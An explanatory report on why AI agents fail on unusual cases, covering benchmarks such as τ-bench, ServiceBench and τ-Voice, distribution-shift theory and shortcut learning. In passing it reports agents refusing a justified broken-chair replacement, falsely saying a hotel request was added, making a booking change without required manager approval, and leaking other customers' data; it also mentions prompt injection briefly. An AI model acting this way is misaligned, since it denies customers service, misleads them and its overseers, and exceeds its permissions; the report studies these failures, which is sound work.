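# Why AI agents fail on unusual cases: complaints, simultaneous failures and atypical patients

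## What counts as a routine case, and what lies outside it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result, until it has finished the task. Companies use agents to serve customers and look after computer systems, and hospitals are trying them out. The best agents now make very few mistakes on common requests, but they often do much worse on unusual ones. Because unusual requests are a small share of the total, a company can run an agent for months with excellent average figures without noticing the problem. How bad the problem looks depends a good deal on which requests are counted as unusual.

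### One refund, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop for testing agents. One of its customers, Mei Davis, wants to send back a water bottle that cost $54.04. (In the full task she also asks about exchanging a chair and a pet bed, which makes it harder.)

The agent is built around a language model, which reads text and produces more text. The shop instructs the model through a written policy. Under that policy, a customer can return an order only if its status is "delivered", and the refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The shop also gives the model fifteen tools, which are small programs it can call by name. Seven change the records, and the other eight look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a person.

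Mei Davis writes that she wants to return the bottle. At each turn, the model can either send her a message or make one tool call. It first asks for her email address, because the policy requires it to verify her identity. When she answers, the model calls the tool that finds an account by email. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Another call fetches the order, which has the status "delivered". The model lists the details of the return and asks her to confirm them. It calls the return tool only after she explicitly says yes, giving the order number, the item number and her credit card. The order's status changes to "return requested". She wants nothing else, so the conversation ends. Yao and colleagues set a limit of 30 actions so that an agent that goes wrong cannot continue forever.

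A case is routine if cases of its kind are common in the data developers used to train or test the agent and the written rules cover it. A case is atypical if it is rare in that data or the written rules do not cover it. Rarity in the data is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used in training or testing and those the agent handles in actual use. Whether a case is routine therefore depends on the agent, and it can change. If the shop writes a new rule, for example, some complaints that were atypical become routine.

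### Three cases outside the routine

A customer receives a broken chair and asks for an identical replacement. The request is ordinary, but the shop's policy doesn't mention damaged goods. Its exchange rule lets customers swap an item for the same product in a different option, such as another colour. Read literally, that excludes the replacement, which almost any shop assistant would send. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) treats the chair as an example of a policy gap, where the written rules differ from what the organisation actually wants, and counts sending the replacement as the correct answer. An agent that refuses is therefore wrong, even though it is following its instructions. The shop's software would allow the replacement, because the exchange tool that Yao and colleagues published checks that the new item is in stock and of the same product, but not that it differs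 from the old one.

The outage is an invented case, though engineers will recognise it. An online shop's payment page starts failing because the database's disk is full. Half an hour earlier, somebody changed a network setting, and a third of requests now never reach the database. The company has a protocol, a written procedure, for each fault but none for both together, and the symptoms overlap. An agent that finds the full disk, frees up space and sees the errors drop has good reason to think it has finished, even though the network fault remains.

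Agents struggle to diagnose outages even without such a trap. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* test, agents examine stored snapshots of failing computer systems and name the components responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

The patient, also invented, is a 72-year-old woman with diabetes who tells a hospital's intake agent that she has felt sick and very tired since the morning. She is having a heart attack, but she has no chest pain, the symptom most descriptions list first, so her account resembles many harmless cases and few dangerous ones. Her jaw also aches, but she doesn't mention it because she thinks a tooth is the cause. Good protocols for heart attacks exist, but the agent has to suspect a heart attack before it can use them. To suspect one, it needs to know about the jaw ache,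 which it will learn only by asking.

### How τ-bench scores an agent

Much of the evidence on customer-service agents comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), the test that includes the Mei Davis case, and from its successors. A second language model plays the customer, working from a private brief that gives the customer's identity, wishes and mood. Mei Davis, for example, is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent sees only what the customer writes, and the customer doesn't see the agent's tool calls. The first version of τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

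After each conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct end state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the refund amount. The agent passes if both checks succeed, regardless of how it worded its messages.

Checking the database is stricter than reading the conversation, because an agent can sound as if it has finished a task when it hasn't. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a quiet-room request when the special-requests field was still empty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations from a later version of τ-bench and scored each in several ways. A language model that judged the transcripts agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent had made a change it shouldn't have, and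 the judge passed at least 10 of them.

The method itself has faults. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the expected state. Princeton HAL's results page for the airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys. The simulated customers also make mistakes, and *Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 paper, calls them unreliable proxies for human users.

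A deeper limit for unusual cases is that the care that makes τ-bench trustworthy also tends to remove the cases that no rule covers. Its tasks are scored by comparison with one correct end state, which works only if there is exactly one, so Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and reworded the customer's brief until they could find no ambiguity. Later audits found tasks whose answer key contradicted the written policy. The normal remedy is to correct the key, but Choi and colleagues kept these tasks as material, including the one about the broken chair.

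Yao and colleagues introduced a second measure as well, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k repeated tries. If an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k tries from the successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all the tries. The score is the average over tasks. Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times:

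| | Refund | Exchange | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Both agents have the same plain average, pass^1, but the shop can rely on agent A for one task and on agent B for none.

Kundu and Milletari describe a real case in which a traveller wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that needs a manager's approval first. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 tries. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the fault.

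### How good routine performance is now

In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In retail, its average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added 114 telecom tasks. In these tasks, the customer's phone does not work, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair because only the customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the device. Each task combines two to nine smaller faults from a fixed set, and the policy contains procedures for handling them. The program then tests the final state directly, for example whether the phone has service. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

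Agents now pass nearly all of the telecom tasks. Choi and colleagues left these tasks out of their experiments because pass rates on the public leaderboard had reached about 98%. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which reports independent runs, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 share the lead at 99.1%, or about one failure in 114 tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash follows at 98.8%. None of the three comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models are stronger overall, so the ranking probably no longer separates strong agents from weaker ones.

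A phone with nine faults is still routine by the definition above, though it may look more like the outage than the refund. Every fault comes from a known set, and the written procedures cover them all. Agents went from near zero to near perfect on such tasks in under two years, which is a fair measure of how fast they improve once a kind of case is familiar and has rules.

Agents do worse on other routine work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks, and they passed between 64% and 84% of them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, with policies of up to 3,684 words and as many as 19 actions in a task. Claude Opus 5 came first, solving 66.5% of the tasks on a single try, but it solved only 47.5% on all 20 tries (pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once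 in 20 tries but only 11% every time.

The lowest figures come from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, an extension of its τ-bench. In it, a banking agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark launched, completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when the testers gave it the right documents. GPT-5.2 is some way behind current models, which probably score higher.

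### What "collapse" means here

Collapse here means a fall in performance on atypical cases that the average score does not reveal. Suppose 2% of a hypothetical shop's cases are atypical and its agent gets 99% of the routine ones right. If the agent also gets 90% of the atypical cases right, its average is 98.8%. If it gets only 30% of them right, its average is still 97.6%. On a test the size of the telecom set, that difference is between one and two tasks, which is easy to attribute to chance. But over 10,000 cases, an agent with the lower score would fail 140 of the 200 atypical cases and 98 of the 9,800 routine ones, so atypical cases would account for more than half of its failures.

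The pass^k measure doesn't help much with this either. It detects inconsistency, but an agent can fail consistently, for example by refusing every request to replace a broken chair. An agent that fails the same two tasks in every hundred, every time, has a pass^k of 98% however large k is.

A task can be hard without being unusual. The agents of 2025 failed the long telecom tasks even though the rules covered every step, and the banking tasks were hard partly because they required so much reading. A low score on unusual cases is therefore weak evidence that agents fail because the cases are unusual if those cases were also longer or more complicated than the routine ones. Choi and colleagues address this by writing simpler variants of their tasks. In the original chair task, the customer first asks for a return and then switches to wanting a replacement. In the simplest variant, the customer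 asks for the replacement straight away, so if an agent still refuses, the length of the conversation can't be the reason.

Deliberate attacks are another separate category, because the attacker chooses the input to make the agent misbehave. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. If the wording works, the attacker can reuse it right away on any other agent that will read it. The customer with the broken chair only wants a working chair, and how often such customers appear doesn't depend on the agent's weaknesses.

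## Why agents do worse on inputs unlike those they were built for

Machine-learning systems usually become less accurate on cases that differ from those they learned from. Researchers developed most of the theory behind this on classifiers, which are much simpler than agents. A classifier takes one input, such as an email, and gives it a label, such as "spam". The theory only partly applies to agents, but it explains why a system can score well on familiar cases and still do badly on unfamiliar ones.

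### Three forms of distribution shift

Let x stand for everything the agent reads in a case (the customer's message, the records, the shop's policy) and y for the right response. The cases in a given setting follow a probability distribution with two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely response y is to be right for that input. Distribution shift is any change in their product, p(x, y).

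If only the input distribution p(x) changes, the agent sees different inputs, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A customer who reports a broken chair by phone instead of typing, or who describes it in dialect, wants the same help as other customers with a broken chair.

In a changed mix, every kind of case is familiar, but the proportions change. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying shift, treats all cases as a mixture of groups, p(x, y) = Σ q_d · p_d(x, y), where only the weights q_d change. After a storm, for example, an airline's agent gets the usual kinds of request, but far more of them are rebookings. A changed mix is normally a special case of changed inputs, but it deserves separate treatment because the airline could inspect every request individually and find nothing new.

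The link between input and right answer, p(y | x), can also change. Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The right answer to a refund request on day 20 changes from approval to refusal. Agents have an advantage over classifiers here because they read the policy as part of x, so they see the new rule if the shop rewrites it. But if managers change their practice without updating the text, x contains no sign of the change.

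Real shifts usually combine these forms. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to work out how much each contributes. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It learned from West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and managed only 61% in Maryland. Write R_P(x) for its average error on people with characteristics x in West Virginia, R_Q(x) for the same in Maryland, and S for a distribution concentrated on people who are common in both states. The rise in error is the sum of three differences:

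- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard in West Virginia.
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] is large if people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states.
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is large if Maryland has many people of kinds that were rare in the West Virginia data.

Each has its own remedy. Developers can give the hard cases more weight in training, collect new answers (or record more about each person), or gather examples of the missing groups. The comparison of answers covers only the kinds of people found in both states, because a kind of case that never occurred in training has no old answer to compare with the new one.

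### The Ben-David bound

How bad can the loss get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for classifiers that answer yes or no. They call the setting with plentiful labelled data the source, S, and the setting where the classifier will work the target, T. For any classifier h from a set H of possible classifiers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

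The error rate on the target, ε_T(h), is at most the error rate on the source plus a distance between the two settings plus a constant. The distance compares pairs of classifiers:

d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) It is large if two classifiers can agree on nearly all source inputs but disagree on many target inputs, because source data can't show which is right. The constant λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, of any single classifier in H. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both settings.

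To prove the bound, call the classifier with that lowest combined error h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source, and they disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 2%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

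The error in the target setting may also be far lower than the bound, which is only an upper limit. Using the bound requires input samples from both settings, and λ depends on the correct answers in the target setting, which are usually missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as non-estimable.

The difficulties are worse for language models. A large neural network can represent so many classifiers that, if source and target inputs are distinguishable at all, some pair of classifiers will agree on almost all source inputs and almost no target inputs. Then ½ d is close to 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 100%. An agent's actions at each step also affect what it reads next, so the target distribution isn't fixed in advance.

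Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers often disclose little or none of their training data, so outsiders can't measure how far a new case lies from it. A company could use its own test set as the source instead and measure the distance from that, since the bound holds for any model in the class H, however it was trained. But the company still wouldn't know which unusual cases were in the model's training data.

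Even if the training data were fully disclosed, it would be of several kinds. Wang and colleagues distinguish the huge body of text a model first learns from, the later examples of following instructions, and the feedback that shapes its behaviour after that. A case can be common in one and absent from another. Complaints about broken chairs are surely plentiful on the web, but examples of an agent handling one with a shop's tools may be very rare. An agent that mishandles the chair complaint may therefore still have learned what shops normally do.

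### The same agent with a different mix

An agent's average score can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the agent performs as well as before on each kind of case. For example, an agent that succeeds on 98% of routine cases and 40% of atypical ones has an average success rate of 95.1% when 5% of cases are atypical (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%). If the atypical share rises to 20%, the average falls to 86.4% (0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 40%).

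Every additional percentage point of atypical cases lowers this agent's average success rate by 0.58 points. When their share rises from 5% to 20%, failures per 10,000 cases rise from 490 to 1,360. A manager who saw only the totals might well blame the latest software update. At the new mix, perfect performance on routine cases would raise the average only from 86.4% to 88%, while raising success on atypical cases from 40% to 60% would bring it to 90.4%.

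A product recall or a storm can change the mix of requests an agent receives overnight. A company can also change it deliberately by sending simple requests to a self-service page and leaving the agent with the rest. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents in this situation. Callers to a bank or an insurer reach the agent only after self-service has rejected their requests.

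In real data, a model's accuracy can be much lower for some groups than on average. One of the WILDS datasets is used to test whether models can recognise toxic online comments, some of which mention particular demographic groups. A standard model was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time on its worst group.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is one of the best understood possible causes of the 40% in that example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Typically the rule uses a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but has no necessary connection with it.

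In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Both rules fit the training data equally well. The distance in the Ben-David bound measures this kind of difference, where two rules agree on the source data but disagree on the target data.

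Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Image models that learned about cows from pictures of pasture fail to recognise a cow on a beach. People are a little slower to recognise an object in an unusual place, but they make far fewer mistakes than these models. More data does not reliably fix the problem, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections too.

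Agents can rely on a tool's name instead of its description. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 6,050 examples of using tools for map searches and calculations. In one test, they kept a tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to forbid using it. Versions of the model trained to imitate correct solutions lost 50 to 68 percentage points of accuracy, while the original model lost 30. Training on routine tasks had apparently made the model rely more on the name.

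In another test, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, as its description stated. The imitating versions tended to keep using 0.5. Versions trained by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, handled both changes better. But both kinds did badly when Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which two tools had to run. Much larger models would probably do better on all of these tests.

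### Leaving the script, and picking up the phone

Two experiments come closer to real conversations. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, that tries to persuade people to leave their homes as a wildfire approaches. The agent chatted by text with volunteers who each played a resident from a written profile, such as a babysitter who doesn't want to move the children without their parents' approval or a man who doesn't want to interrupt his work. After each conversation, the volunteer reported whether the agent had convinced them. Overall, the three versions of the agent succeeded in about three-quarters of the 162 conversations.

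When volunteers behaved as the script led the researchers to expect, the success rate was 77–84%. When they made new demands or otherwise departed from the script, it was 47–60%. The goal and the model were the same, so unfamiliar input may explain the gap, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of conversations in each group or define a departure from the script. The volunteers also decided for themselves whether to depart from it. Those who were getting poor answers had more reason to make new demands, so some departures may have been a result of failure and not its cause.

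In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) controlled the change in inputs themselves. They took 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench and had a simulated customer speak them aloud to voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The final database check stayed the same. In the clean condition, the customer was polite and spoke with an American accent in a quiet room. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, gaps in the audio, interruptions and remarks to somebody else.

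| | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Ray and colleagues conclude that voice agents under realistic conditions keep only 30–45% of text performance. But that figure compares different models, so it combines the effect of speech with the effect of using a weaker model. GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, completed 54% in text, barely more than the best voice agent on clean audio. The fairer measure of shift is each agent's drop from clean to realistic audio, which was between 17% and 28% of its clean score.

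In the retail tasks, accents alone took xAI's agent from 48% to 30% but Google's only from 45% to 44%. (The accents came from synthetic voices, so these results are only indicative.) Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out, and couldn't open the account. But among 48 failures on tasks that most agents passed with clean audio, the reviewers attributed as many to errors in the agent's logic as to its transcription (16 each).

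### Are unusual cases simply harder?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still deny that unfamiliarity explains much of the fall. A resident who keeps raising objections is harder for anyone to persuade, and a speaker on a noisy line is harder to follow. If people fail on the same cases, agents may do worse because those cases are harder, not because of how agents learn.

To tell whether a model does worse because inputs are unfamiliar or because they are harder, researchers can keep the test cases fixed and change the training data. WILDS includes such a comparison for a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Trained on European fields, the model scored 49.6% on North American ones, which might be harder simply because the wheat grows more densely. Another model, whose training included some North American pictures, scored 63.3% on the same test. Difficulty can't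 explain that 13.7-point gap, though it may explain much of the second model's shortfall from 100%.

Lv and colleagues took a similar approach, altering 30% of their agent's training examples by renaming tools, inserting unexpected replies or making tasks impossible. They did not use the specific variations in the test. On the tool with the forbidding description, the drop shrank from 50 points to 4, so for this small model, nearly all of the drop came from its training.

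The DiPS experiments include another example, though Zhang and colleagues present it for a different purpose. They gave the agent persuasion strategies drawn from earlier conversations with particular residents and tried each strategy five times on every simulated resident. Bob's strategy worked on Bob all five times but never on Ross, Lindsay, Ana or Tom. Ross's strategy worked on those four every time but on Bob only once. The numbers are tiny and the residents were language models, but none of these residents was hard to persuade in general, so difficulty alone can't explain the pattern.

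Another way to estimate how much of the fall is due to difficulty is to give experienced staff the same routine and atypical cases. Suppose staff fell from 97% on the routine cases to 75% on the atypical ones, while the agent fell from 98% to 40%. Difficulty would plausibly explain 22 points of the agent's 58-point fall, and the other 36 would need another explanation. Staff are also more familiar with some kinds of case than others, so this measures difficulty for people with a particular background.

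Zhang and colleagues also report results for human operators with four of the same residents. The operators convinced the resident in 68 of 76 attempts (89%), and the agent in 56 of 78 (72%). They did equally well with Bob. With Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly patients, the operators succeeded in 27 of 29 attempts and the agent in 9 of 18, which suggests Ross was not an especially hard case for a person. But the operators faced experimenters who chose from recorded lines, while the agent faced volunteers who could type anything. The operators also had a vehicle to send, and the agent's basic instructions don't mention one, so some of the gap may come from this missing information rather than a weakness in handling unexpected cases.

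The noise and lost sound in τ-Voice remove information, so they would hinder people too. Accents are a better test because the speaker still says all the same words, and software can cope with them, as Google's agent does. In a related design, medical researchers alter exam questions so that the familiar pattern no longer leads to the right answer.

### Does broader training close the gap?

If unfamiliarity causes much of the fall in performance, training on more kinds of cases should reduce it. So should reasoning, which gives a model a chance to work through its instructions before defaulting to familiar responses. The newest evidence comes from voice agents. Sierra's *τ-voice* includes a timeline on which the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest jump, 29 points in about two months, came with xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model that reasons.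 The best voice agent's score has risen from 45% to almost 80% of the score of leading text models of late 2025, which was 85%.

Other measurements are less encouraging. According to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, Artificial Analysis ran the same 278 tasks and got 52.1% for the same Grok model. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*, a vendor's blog post from August 2026, reports 56.5% for its successor and 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. So reasoning has clearly helped, but voice models still trail text models by a large margin, and current text models have probably moved further ahead.

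Bhosale and colleagues tested five recent voice systems on new tasks, and the best, again Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49%. One system's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% between settings that differed only in subject matter. The ranking of the systems barely changed from one setting to the next, so they tended to struggle in the same places. They may share a gap in their training, or the tasks there may be harder for any system, but the test results don't show which.

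Broader training also seems to help mainly with the kinds of change it includes. When Lv and colleagues added only unexpected tool replies, the agent's loss on tests with such replies fell from 45 points to 3, but it still lost 30 points on the tool with the forbidding description. Adding only impossible tasks taught the agent to refuse them 99% of the time but left losses of 32 to 39 points on the other tests. Only the full combination helped on every kind of test.

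Wang and colleagues argue that no adjustment to a model can supply a fact that was absent from all its data, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document. They conclude that systems should look up such facts, use a calculator for exact arithmetic, or pass the case to a person. The argument is sound but modest. Its core formal claim is that outside resources extend what a system can handle, which Wang and colleagues concede is true by definition. An agent with a search tool benefits only if it recognises that the case is unfamiliar and searches for the right thing.

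## Unusual complaints: missing facts and missing rules

An agent familiar with every kind of complaint can still handle one badly because it lacks a fact about the case or a rule for dealing with it. It can often get a missing fact by asking the customer or searching the records. A missing rule is harder to supply, because only the company can decide how it wants the complaint handled.

### Compensation before understanding

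*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a test of complaint handling. It has 2,500 scenarios in 184 categories, from airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The researchers started from real complaints that customers had sent to companies such as Delta, Walmart and Uber on the social network X. Most of the exchanges were too short to use unchanged, so the researchers expanded each into a story of about 290 words and inferred what the company's records would show.

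A language model that plays the customer has the whole story, but the agent starts with only the company's record and an opening complaint. It learns the rest as the customer reveals it, which depends partly on the agent's replies. Suppose a customer writes that her chair arrived broken, but hasn't yet mentioned that it is the second broken chair in a month or that she needs it by Saturday. If the agent just apologises and offers her $20, it hasn't addressed the repeated problem or the deadline.

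The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up. GPT-5 then rates it from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how good the process was and how well the outcome fitted the harm, and the total score is the average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models, at about 3.6, and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 2.4. All seven scored higher on outcome than on treatment or process.

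Agents could spend up to $200 on goodwill (discretionary compensation), and they tended to offer it very early. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when it had roughly 19% of the relevant facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slower, but it had made an offer by its second reply in 79% of conversations. On average, it had 26% of the facts at its first offer.

To see how much the missing facts mattered, Ng and colleagues gave agents the customer's whole story at the start. Scores for treatment, process and outcome all rose. The models and the complaints were the same, so the agents were capable of handling them better. They also offered somewhat more money when they knew everything, so some of the earlier offers were probably too low. Most models offered more for severe kinds of complaint than for minor ones. GPT-5's average offer, for example, rose from 21% of the limit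 for minor kinds to 30% for severe ones.

A company might reasonably prefer quick offers anyway. For a cold takeaway, an immediate $10 may suit everybody better than five questions. The harm is greater when the right remedy depends on facts that nobody has established. Averaged over the models, scores were around 3.5 for wrong products and failed replacements, where the remedy is fairly obvious, but only 2.50 for baggage complaints that the airline had failed to follow up and 2.58 for problems with hotel room assignments. Ng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much investigation each complaint needs, though airline and hotel complaints also scored lower in general.

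Agents also waited for passive customers to offer information instead of asking for it, and gave in too easily to very aggressive ones. ServiceBench doesn't record how rare each kind of complaint is, so it provides only indirect evidence about unusual complaints. But a rare complaint is less likely to have an obvious remedy, and the agent will more often have to ask for information.

Ambiguous requests cause similar failures elsewhere. On CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three tries on 80% of the basic tasks, but on only 46% of the tasks where it had to work out which of several things the user meant.

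### Written procedures and past cases

In the main ServiceBench test, agents get no instructions for the particular kind of complaint. Ng and colleagues also tried giving four models written procedures, examples of past cases, or both, which they had prepared from industry examples. The total scores, out of 5, were:

| | No guidance | Past cases | Procedures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
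| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

Procedures raised every model's score by about 0.4 points or more. GPT-5 improved most in its treatment of customers, from 3.17 to 3.86, while its average offer hardly changed, from $53.80 without procedures to $52.58 with them.

Surprisingly, the last column shows that adding past cases to the procedures made every model do worse than with procedures alone. GPT-5 lost about three-quarters of the gain it got from procedures. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because five runs of GPT-5 on 100 scenarios gave averages between 3.50 and 3.59. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reconciling specific examples with general instructions, but didn't test this. The models may also have copied details from past cases that didn't quite fit. If so,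 past cases would be least useful for unusual complaints, which have few close precedents.

Training also helped. Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. On complaints not used in training, its score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, above GPT-5's 3.44 on the same test, and its average offer fell from $86 to $45. They chose the training examples to correct weaknesses found with ServiceBench, so a different test might show a smaller gain. GPT-5 is also several versions old, and newer models probably ask better questions.

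### A second customer with the same name

An agent will ask about a missing fact only if something suggests that a fact is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the company's own software hides the problem. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two reservations under that name. The researchers varied what the search tool returned and counted how often the agent took the irreversible action without asking. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and 36 older models.

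| What the search shows | Older models act | Newest models act |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The older models often acted even when the search result mentioned a second reservation, but they did much better when they could see the reservation itself. The newest models improved greatly: every time the search result's count included a second record, they opened it and then never acted. They were almost as reluctant to act after the note when only one reservation existed, so they sometimes hesitated unnecessarily. But when nothing pointed to a second record, they cancelled the one they saw nearly every time.

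No amount of intelligence can fix that last problem, because an agent's choice can depend only on what it has read. If everything it can read looks the same whether one record matches or two, the agent is equally likely to act before asking a question in both situations. If what it can read differs slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the possible transcripts, which measures how well anyone could tell the situations apart. An instruction to be careful therefore makes the agent ask more often in both situations, even when only one record matches and asking is pointless.

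A user's claims can also mislead an agent. Among older models that reliably acted on a single record, the rate of acting despite a count of two rose from 65% to 78% when the request added that there was only one such record. Claims about the record itself made models less likely to act. When a user said a folder was empty but the tool counted one item in it, models tended to detect the contradiction and stop.

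Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same problem in τ-bench's simulated shop. The shop's tool for finding a customer by name and zip code returns only the first match. This does no harm in the original tasks because no two customers share both. The researchers took 87 of the tasks and added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the tool returned the wrong person, 13 older models changed that person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. They revealed some of that person's data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, made changes to the wrong customer's account in about one conversation in five.

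Returning every match only partly fixes the problem. It cut wrong-account changes to about 4%, counting conversations with the second customer stored before or after the right one, but agents still leaked the other customer's data in 30% of conversations. Hiding part of each street address nearly eliminated the wrong changes, but agents then read out the partly hidden addresses so that the customer could choose. They named the other person's street in almost two-thirds of conversations where this was possible.

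The best fix was to change the tool so that it asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. The agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer, and could not open the wrong account. This assumes the customer is honest and knows the address on file. A stranger who knew the address could access the account, so a real shop would also need proper identity checks.

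The clash of names is artificial, and many real search tools would avoid it. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from outside benchmarks that limit their results, about two in five give no sign when they leave records out, but nearly all of them return at least ten records, enough to show both customers. More generally, some apparent mistakes by agents begin in the software that supplies their facts.

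### A rule among 698 documents

Rules can also be hidden from an agent, as in the banking test in Sierra's τ³-Bench. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks to freeze a bank card. For that card and transaction history, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel the card instead. An agent that freezes the card fails, even though the request sounds routine.

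The 97 tasks require an average of 19 documents and about ten tool calls each. Some of the tools, 51 in all, appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find them there. The simulated customers can also change the situation partway through. For instance, after the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer may say that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

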